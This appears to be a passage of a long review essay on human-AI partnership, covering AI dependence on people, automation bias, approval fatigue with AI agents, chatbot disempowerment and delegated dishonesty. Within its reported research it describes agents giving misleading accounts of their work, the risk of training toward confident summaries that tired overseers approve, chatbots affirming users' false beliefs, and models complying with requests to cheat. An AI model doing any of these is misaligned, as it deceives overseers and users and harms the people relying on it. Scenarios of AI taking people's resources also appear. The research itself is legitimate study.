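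Smith sees the danger too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but most of them disappeared once their owners had better uses for the land and labour that horses required. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he explained that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible, and he asked for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. He expects most governments to intervene if people's lives are at stake. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments may feel less pressure to intervene once they no longer need their citizens' taxes.

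Mohseni's argument requires only an AI that can use the resources people have, whatever its goal, so it applies even if AI has no wish to dominate. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told TIME in January 2024 that AI systems will be "subservient to us" because people set their goals. He argued that a wish to dominate comes from evolution in social species and is unrelated to intelligence, so engineers would have to build it in, which he thought would be stupid. But if AI does remain a tool, the people who control it become the other party to the bargain, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. LeCun also said that good AI would defeat badly behaved AI, as police and armies deal with violent people, but this is reassuring only to those who trust whoever controls the good AI.

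An AI that doesn't need people might have no reason to bother them. Mohseni attributes this argument to Barnett (2024) and accepts part of it. If an AI can achieve all its goals without affecting what people have, failed bargaining ends the mutualism but leaves people no worse off than before it began. People do lose if the AI competes with them for land, energy or materials, which it can do without violence by outbidding them.

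Mohseni also points out that people may want more than an income. If they value being able to correct the AI, it has to care enough about them to accept correction, even if its own goals are modest. The AI gives up more by allowing more effective correction, so it also has to care more about people.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. An AI that could profit from years of honest trade would have a reason not to seize what it wanted. As Mohseni notes, this reason lasts only while trading with people is worth more than cheating them, and Salib and Goldstein themselves exclude the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people. Laws could still protect people after that, but only if they were enforced, either by another AI or by a restriction built into the AI itself. The first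 would make people's protection depend on the enforcing AI's concern for them, and the second is a kind of alignment.

Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted, which seems to offer the best hope for people. Mitochondria, which supply animal and plant cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside larger cells for over a billion years. But most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, so the host controls them. Mohseni argues that such partners survive either because the host still needs them or because it controls their reproduction. The host's need can end, as it did when a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way of doing its mitochondria's essential work and then lost them altogether. People who survived because AI controlled their reproduction would be more like a domesticated crop such as maize than like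 partners, even if they lived well.

### How much AI still needs people

Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less and less, but the history of work gives some reason to doubt this. Smith points out that despite decades of automation, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, and that new jobs such as digital marketing replaced old ones. If new tasks for people keep appearing, θ may never get close to 1. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what to calculate, and AI increasingly does both.

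An AI that could improve itself would need fewer people to build its successors, so AI companies' own research is a good place to look for a change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. The company also found no sustained doubling of the pace of development, so Claude may have taken over part of the work without making the whole much faster.

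Outside laboratories, people in Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues' study of Perplexity's Computer agent moved to a later part of the job rather than becoming unnecessary.

None of these findings measures θ. The share of tasks that AI performs can be a poor guide to how well it would manage without people, because a production process can fail if one step is missing. Suppose AI did 99% of the work of running a data centre, but only people could replace a burnt-out transformer. If people stopped cooperating, the data centre would run until the transformer failed and then stop, so in the model the AI would still be highly dependent on people.

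AI depends on people to run mines, chip factories and power stations as well as to do research, and the physical work may be the slowest to change. To become independent, AI would need robots that could run the whole supply chain. Smith cites a rule of thumb that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years, which suggests that better software alone won't make computing power easy to produce. But expensive factories don't necessarily need many workers, and the few people who run them might be the only ones to gain leverage.

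The evidence supports Mohseni's assumption for some kinds of research and office work, but not yet for the supply chain as a whole. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of AI's labour, chips and power still requires people, as well as how capable AI is. A model could score very highly on every reasoning test and still need thousands of people to keep it running.

### The chatbot as parasite

Dependence on AI could also stop the partnership from benefiting people. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, imagine someone who can either find things out from the world, with some effort, or ask a chatbot, which is easier but less likely to give a good answer. The more this person asks the chatbot, the less practice they get at finding things out and the more effort it takes when they try, so they ask the chatbot again. The chatbot learns about them and their surroundings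 from every question, and its guesses become more convincing. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call the relationship parasitic if the machine gains information while the person loses the ability to cope without it.

Hu-Bolz and Stovold built a simulation of a user, a machine and the user's environment, each of which can be in one of two states. For example, the user knows either a lot or a little about a task. The simulated user learns by trial and error which kinds of prompt bring the best results. They measured how much each party's past behaviour helped predict what the other would do next. In one set of runs, the user strongly influenced the machine, but the machine hardly influenced the user. Hu-Bolz and Stovold take this one-way flow of information as a sign of parasitism.

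In Hu-Bolz and Stovold's simulation, the user learned little partly because of the settings they chose. They set the machine's influence on the user to 0.1, compared with 6 in the runs where the two were closely linked. Those settings also fit their story badly, since the person in it relies on the chatbot more and more. The simulation involved no real people and no actual chatbot. Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with real-world data, and they plan user studies to do so.

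A one-way flow of information isn't necessarily parasitism. In Mohseni's model, people can't use any land or energy that the AI keeps. But someone who tells a chatbot about their job still knows everything they knew before. If the chatbot gains and they lose nothing, the relationship is closer to commensalism, like that of the barnacle and the whale. To show that the chatbot is a parasite, researchers would have to find that its users end up worse off than similar people who don't use one.

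If people lose the ability to work without an AI assistant, they also lose bargaining power. If the company behind the assistant doubles its price, an accountant who can still prepare a tax return by hand can refuse, but one who has forgotten how will probably pay, even if the new price leaves her worse off than before she started using the assistant.

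## Do people trust machine decisions to the right degree?

People have calibrated trust when they rely on a machine as much as its reliability on the task warrants. An accountant who accepts whatever her AI assistant suggests may be acting sensibly if it is nearly always right, and recklessly if it isn't. A person and a machine together can outperform the machine alone only if the person knows when to overrule it. Advocates of partnership therefore need people to judge the machine's reliability well, but critics doubt that people usually know when to overrule it.

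### Pairs against the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

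The researchers measured these gaps with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, or how widely scores spread. This let them combine tests with different scales. The pairs scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better partner. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would be a loss of 2.3 points.

The pairs fell 0.27 short of the better partner when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets each partner do a different part. For example, a person can think up a picture and leave the AI to fill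 in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer.

It also mattered who was better at the task. Pairs did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the better partner, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was. In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, that is another reason to expect pairs to gain less often as AI improves.

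Most of these experiments tested software that sorts cases into categories, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that they predate today's leading language models. The average loss also depends on which years are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss.

The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a review that software carries out and keeps up to date. In it, human-AI pairs scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better partner alone. The margins of error for this shortfall and the earlier one overlap, so pairs haven't necessarily become worse, but newer AI hasn't closed the gap either. Results vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular pair.

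Of the 1,955 comparisons with people working alone, only 171 also measured the AI working alone. The rest, more than 90%, could show that the AI helped people, but not that people and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

### Doctors with AI

Medicine has some of the clearest recent comparisons because researchers can often check a diagnosis against a known answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians gained almost nothing from using the model, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

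Better design can help. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of 70 clinicians with a chatbot customised for collaboration, which combined the clinician's opinion with the AI's and added critiques. Clinicians who used it scored 82% or 85%, depending on whose opinion came first, compared with 75% for those using their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

Three other studies tested narrower tasks:

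- *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared treatment decisions in only five cases.
- *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* looked for a missing structure in the brains of unborn babies.
- *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* asked health professionals to rate explanations of end-of-life care.

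| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, average points | 29.0 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Fetal ultrasound, senior doctors | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97% |
| Written explanations, share of ratings at 4 or above | 64.6% | 85.4% | 53.3% |

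Doctors with AI did better than the AI alone only in the last two rows. The written explanations fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding about creative work, since the AI drafted them and a physician revised them. The ultrasound result is less certain because the AI's 97% is an average over several sets of images, while the pair's 98.1% comes from one set. The difference of about one point may have little to do with the doctors.

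A patient may care more about whether AI improves on an unaided doctor, particularly if the law requires a doctor to decide, and the results on this question are more encouraging. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that doctors detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it. They also correctly cleared 87% of healthy cases with AI, up from 82%, though the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. *Telemedicine and artificial intelligence in family medicine practice* pooled three trials, which suggest that AI roughly doubled family doctors' odds of getting a diagnosis or a decision right.

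### Relying too little and too much

A person and a machine working together can do worse than they should because the person ignores the machine's good advice or follows its bad advice. Psychologists call reluctance to follow software's advice "algorithm aversion", and people may develop it after seeing the software make a mistake. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow the software's advice too readily.

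Radiologists are an example of under-reliance on AI. In *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School describes an experiment in which 227 of them read chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure of accuracy, so most of them could have improved by relying on it, but on average they did not. Rajpurkar's team found that they gave its output too little weight, which he calls "automation neglect". They may have done so without disliking the software, since a specialist who has read X-rays for 20 years has good reason to trust her own judgment and may not know that the AI is more accurate.

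The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites an experiment at Volvo Cars as an example of over-reliance. Almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. They needed no special training to see that the car was about to hit something, and they could have corrected it but didn't do so in time.

Fixing one of these errors can make the other worse. A prominent warning that the AI makes mistakes might save some of the drivers, but it would give the radiologists another reason to discount advice they already undervalued. Researchers therefore need to know how often people accept the machine's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong, because an overall score doesn't distinguish the two.

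### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both rates in three experiments with 1,372 people. They used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

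In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could also consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on any question. Hidden instructions, chosen at random, told the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation in both cases. People could ignore the chatbot and type their own answer.

| | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
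| Chatbot gave correct answers | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gave wrong answers | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence in their own answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

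Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the problem. In their theory, AI is a "System 3" that operates alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in today's decisions as the other two. That claim is too broad for their seven trick questions to establish.

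It is also hard to tell from the answers how much people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and more than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were wrong. Some of those who "followed" it would probably have made the same mistake anyway. Others may have thought about its explanation and found it convincing. But the drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that the chatbot misled some people who would otherwise have been right.

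By the same figures, people relied on the chatbot too little. When it was always right, they still got 29% of the questions wrong, largely because they often didn't ask it. This was reasonable, since nobody had told them how reliable it was. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot scored about 51%, slightly more than those without it. Advice that was wrong half the time did no harm on average because people found the questions so hard on their own.

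The third experiment tested whether people could do better if they had a reason to. Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every question whether they had been right. These people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of its correct answers, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. This is the best evidence for the idea of surrender because it suggests that many people could have caught the mistakes but hadn't tried.

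Even with payment and feedback, people answered only 45.5% of questions correctly when the chatbot gave a wrong answer, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. This 19-point gap was larger than the control group's 12-point gap. Payment and feedback improved people's own reasoning at least as much as their resistance to bad advice.

### What people say about their trust

Shaw and Nave also asked participants how much they trusted AI. In the first experiment, those who reported more trust were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. The odds of doing so were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust.

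Surveys about larger decisions show a weaker connection. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) surveyed 610 people on whether they would rather have an AI or a human assess their creditworthiness, interview them for a job or judge them in a criminal case. People who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to accept the AI. The correlation was 0.16 for credit and 0.18 for criminal judgment, which means trust accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers in each case. In hiring, too, the difference between people with more and less trust was very small. The paper concludes that such differences are unlikely to matter much in practice.

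People who gave authority more weight in moral questions were no more willing than others to let an AI judge a crime and, if anything, were slightly less willing.

The respondents were hardly typical. The researchers recruited computer science students in Milan, then others through them, and more than 60% of the sample was under 26. They collected the answers between November 2022 and January 2024, when chatbots were new to most people. More importantly, they asked about hypothetical decisions. Someone can sincerely say that only a human should judge a criminal case and still accept a chatbot's summary of the evidence without checking it.

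Opinion surveys alone can't show whether people trust a system to the right degree, because they don't measure how good the system is. Preferring a human loan officer, for example, may be a mistake if the officer is careless and the software is accurate, but it makes sense for an applicant whose rent payments the software ignores.

### Approving an agent's actions

Companies often respond to these problems by requiring a person to approve what the machine does. For example, The Straits Times reported that Amazon has told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

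*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having a person approve an AI agent's actions gives much less protection than it seems to. A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis compares one claim with one patient's records, but someone who supervises an agent has to follow a plan as the agent carries it out, and each step depends on earlier ones.

Suppose an agent buying a washing machine for a man asks him, "Pay $640 to this shop?" He can see that the price is under his limit, but the question doesn't show whether the agent misread the reviews, missed a delivery charge or skipped a shop that sells the same machine for $560. The agent's log may contain the answers, but it could be hundreds of lines long, and Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's own account of its work can be misleading.

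Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Yet someone who approves every step will be right 49 times out of 50, so they can easily learn to click "yes" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". The user is poorly placed to resist it because they also want the job finished.

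Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers also took shortcuts, assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study at an American technology company, where generative AI raised productivity but also brought fatigue and weaker decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that careless approval could eventually make the agents worse. If developers count every approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans that tired people approve quickly. The next version would then be harder to supervise. They haven't shown that this has happened. They also expect supervisors to lose the skills they need to spot errors.

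### Making people think first

Mitchell and colleagues want designers to put some of the effort back. Before an important action, the software could ask users to record their own view and only then show the agent's recommendation. It could also ask what assumption their approval depends on, or what evidence would change their mind. Someone who has to write "I'm assuming this price includes delivery" may go and check. Their position paper reports no experiment, so the case for these questions depends on tests of similar measures.

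In a study of 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate* compared those who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's with those who saw the AI's first. Those who diagnosed first scored 82% and the others 85%, a difference that could be chance, so forming an opinion first brought no clear benefit. But this was a weak test of the idea, because the AI was better than the clinicians and protecting their independent judgment could do little to help. A fairer test would include many cases in which the AI is wrong.

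In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rejected more bad advice when both the payment and the feedback changed, so nobody can tell which change helped. In most jobs, the feedback would be hard to provide. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

Feedback may matter most. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' review. When the AI explained its answers, people and AI tended to gain from working together if the people also learned whether they had been right, and to lose if they didn't. An explanation can teach someone when to trust the AI, but without feedback it may only make the AI more persuasive. Requiring users to write a reason for approving an agent's action could fail in the same way, because they can copy the agent's reason.

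A company could supply the missing feedback by planting known errors in an agent's output and telling people when they miss one. Mitchell and colleagues propose this, and it would work even where real results take years to arrive. They acknowledge that it would be a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge employees' performance. They also mention early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

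Stopping to ask a person questions also takes time. In the Perplexity study, the Computer agent cut a task from an estimated 269 minutes to 36. If it stopped 20 times and each question took a minute to answer, the task would take 56 minutes, and most of the saving would remain. But ten such questions would add ten minutes to a five-minute errand. Rushing the answers could defeat the purpose of asking. When Shaw and Nave gave people only 30 seconds per question, the share of questions they answered correctly without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%.

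Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes. Suppose the man values his time at $30 an hour, so a one-minute check costs him 50 cents. If 2% of payments are mistakes that cost $100 to fix, and the check catches a quarter of the mistakes he would otherwise miss, it saves him 50 cents on average (0.02 × 0.25 × $100), and he breaks even. If a mistake would cost $5,000, the same check saves him $25 on average. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' advice to save such questions for consequential actions and let the agent take harmless ones without asking.

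### Deciding in advance who decides

People can also avoid having to judge in each case whether to trust the AI if someone works out beforehand when to use it. Rajpurkar's experiment suggests one such rule. AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and it did harm when it was unsure. He proposes letting the AI read the X-rays it is confident about and giving the rest to doctors, who would see the AI's opinion only when they are uncertain.

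The fetal ultrasound study combined the AI's estimate with the doctor's confidence, using a formula that weighted them 70% to 30% for junior doctors and equally for senior doctors. Because the researchers had set these weights in advance, a junior doctor didn't have to know how far to trust the software.

There is little general evidence on how well fixed rules for dividing work between people and AI perform. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review assigned separate parts of the task to each in advance. Their average gain over the better partner was 0.22, but with so few results this could easily be due to chance. A fixed rule can also go out of date when a company updates its software. Still, such rules weaken the critics' argument, since a partnership doesn't need every user to have calibrated trust if someone competent has tested the system and set the rule. But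 whoever sets the rule gains a good deal of power over the decision.

### What would settle the question

For a given kind of decision, the most useful experiment would compare people alone, the AI alone and the pair on the same cases, under the real job's workload and time limits. It would record how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice. If the pair clearly beat the better partner, people's trust would be good enough for working together to improve decisions. If the pair did worse than the AI alone, the two acceptance rates would show whether people needed to trust the AI more, trust it less, or get better at recognizing when it fails.

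Such experiments have to be large when the AI is already good. Researchers would need roughly 3,000 cases in each group to reliably detect a rise from 90% to 92%. A trial of 50 or 70 doctors with a few cases each can reveal a big failure but could easily miss a gain that small.

A bank finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. If its software wrongly rejects tenants who would have repaid, the bank's records won't show the mistake. To learn whether its loan officers overrule the software too rarely, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses.

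Measuring predictive accuracy would not be enough to show whether judges trust AI to the right degree in criminal sentencing. Researchers could test whether a judge and an AI together predict reoffending better than either does alone, but that kind of test could not show whether five years in prison is a just punishment for a robbery, because people who agree on every fact of the case may still disagree about the punishment.

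## Do delegated decisions still express a person's values?

A judge who lets an AI system estimate the risk that a robber will reoffend can still decide himself what sentence would be fair. If he also accepts the sentence the system recommends, it may not reflect his own idea of justice. Whether it does bears on his autonomy, which *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) defines as the ability to decide and act by values that are largely one's own.

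Autonomy in this sense requires competence and authenticity. A competent person has the abilities they need to act on their values, such as memory, planning and self-control. Their values are authentic if they are their own rather than the product of distortion or improper outside influence.

### How good advice can weaken autonomy

Suppose a woman asks an assistant every month how to divide her pay between savings, holidays and care for her mother, and every answer is sensible. She gets less practice at weighing these things herself, so she may become worse at it. She also can't tell which answers to question, because AI systems usually give no warning when they are likely to be wrong. After two years, she may put savings ahead of her mother without having decided to.

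Buijsman and colleagues cite some evidence for such effects. In one study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work without it. In another, students gave classmates better feedback with an AI tool but did significantly worse once the researchers removed it.

People who argue that AI advice erodes autonomy cite a 2023 experiment as evidence that it can change opinions unnoticed. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. Their own opinions afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it didn't. Because the assistant was biased, the experiment is weak evidence about good advice. The argument that good advice erodes autonomy is stronger for people's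 competence than for their values.

Some losses of autonomy are harmless. Buijsman and colleagues would not worry much about a programmer who can no longer write code alone but produces better code with AI. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. People can sometimes recover a skill just by working without AI, but someone whose values have changed will judge the change by the new values.

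They propose that a change of values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. Otherwise the person cannot ask whether the new value fits who they are. The woman could ask this if her assistant showed her once a year how its recommendations and her spending had changed. But the condition is hard to apply. Children absorb many of their parents' values without noticing, and few people would call all of those values inauthentic.

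### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgments untrue to their own values, or act against those values.

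One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the land is only scrub, when endangered species live there. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife. Or she might ask it to draft her public comment because she is short of time, and the draft might not express her view.

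The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. By their definition, a visit to the doctor has this potential too, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. Whether the patient loses anything depends on whether the doctor does what the patient would consider best for them.

A small Claude model first removed conversations in which the user had malicious intentions and those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the rating was at least moderate, it also checked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user who regretted following the advice.

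| What may be distorted | Most common way it could happen | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude agrees with a doubtful belief the user already holds | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Claude passes judgment on someone's character | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Claude writes a complete script for the user to follow | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

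Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind varied widely by subject. It was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health or society, and below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband has far more at stake morally than a programmer who asks why a loop never ends.

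Some users came to believe that Claude had confirmed a conspiracy against them and ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of them expressed no regret. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". They seem to have recognised only after sending the message that it did not express their values.

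The method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so the lack of detected cases is weak evidence that such distortions are rare. For example, a man who has adopted Claude's low opinion of his brother will probably think he now sees his brother clearly.

### Why users liked the risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs up was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs that users had judged or acted against their own values were rated well below average, probably because those signs often included regret.

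This creates a problem for companies that train chatbots on people's ratings. A user who asks whether her sister is selfish may prefer a confident "yes" over being asked what she expects from a sister. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing answers by its scores didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common, so it did little to correct the problem.

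The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from mid-2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### How far to trust these figures

The study covers a product from one company, Anthropic, whose staff did most of the work. Two of the four authors worked there, including Sharma, who designed and carried out the analysis. The other two had helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment, so they already took the danger seriously. The team published its instructions for rating conversations, so other companies and outside researchers can repeat the work on other chatbots.

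Claude also rated its own conversations. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is an easy test on a four-level scale, since rating every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe cases. The figures depend on how Claude separated the levels, so they give only a rough idea of how common the problem is.

The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked for a breakup message sent it, or whether she was glad a year later that she had. They think actual distortion is probably more common than they could detect.

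The idea of authentic values is also open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues, like the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, hold that values are personal and that people must discover them for themselves. Someone who believes that God or a community's traditions determine what is right would disagree. A devout man who asks his priest whether he may remarry wants to know what his church teaches, and following that teaching may be what he values most.

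### Doctors, friends and clergy

People have always let others help them make decisions. Patients follow their doctors' advice, believers consult clergy, and friends advise each other about marriage. If relying on others in this way meant losing autonomy, few people would ever have had much. Sharma and colleagues likewise write that deference is a problem only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values.

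Advice can also help people find out what they value. Suppose a woman asks a friend whether to take a job in another city. The friend points out that the woman has already turned down three such jobs and mentioned her choir each time. The woman realises that she doesn't want to move. Her friend influenced the decision, but it expresses her values better than the one she would have made alone. A chatbot with access to earlier conversations could do the same, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that retains information about a user's values might reduce distortion.

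Refusing to give a verdict can also be a mistake. Sharma and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when Claude declares a user's partner "abusive" and tells the user to leave. This caution often makes sense because Claude has heard only one side. But some partners are abusive, and a woman who says her partner strangled her needs someone to tell her she is in danger, not ask what she values in a relationship. Sharma and colleagues agree that safety should come first in an acute crisis.

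The values behind a chatbot's advice are harder to see than those behind a doctor's or priest's, and this matters for autonomy. Doctors have ethical training and professional duties, and a priest's beliefs are public, so people know roughly what values inform their advice. A friend's prejudices become familiar over the years. But people may wrongly assume that a chatbot's answers don't reflect any values.

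*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) offers some evidence that people assume AI has no ulterior motives. In one experiment, 302 participants were more willing to have AI check whether someone had followed moral rules than to have it make moral decisions. Asked why, 35% of those who considered rule-checking mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered moral decisions. However, the company that runs an AI system has motives, even though the system itself may not.

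### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating to a machine can also let people do things they would hesitate to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, and someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60.

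The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a machine report them. Those with a machine could instruct it in only one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
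| A machine learning from examples | Choose a set of honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to use the machine, had almost the same results. Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if I roll a 2, report a 6" can hardly avoid knowing that they are cheating. People who instead turn a dial towards profit can get much the same result without having to spell out the lie.

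The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so people who chose at random would have seemed honest 14% of the time, about as often as the participants did. Some participants may have settled on a middle position because they weren't sure what it meant. But the main results held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people, so confusion is unlikely to explain all the difference.

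It is harder to say which behaviour reflects people's real values. The dial may have tempted honest people to do something they would be ashamed to describe. Or it may have shown that many people cared more about looking honest than being honest. Either way, how the machine took instructions affected what people did with it, so a delegated choice is a poor guide to what someone would have done themselves.

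Delegating to a machine may not in itself tempt people to behave badly. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the AI than from the human. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a case in which delegating to machines made people more cooperative. It also describes an older experiment in which people who could choose someone to divide money for them tended to choose whoever would give away the least.

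The bigger difference was in how the agents responded to instructions. When people asked for as much cheating as possible, about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though it cost them money. Köbis and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

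A human assistant's conscience acts as a check on the person giving the orders, and a machine may lack that check. The researchers tried to add one by reminding the models to be honest. The most effective reminder was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. Such a ban works only if someone foresees the particular kind of cheating.

### The gym waiting list

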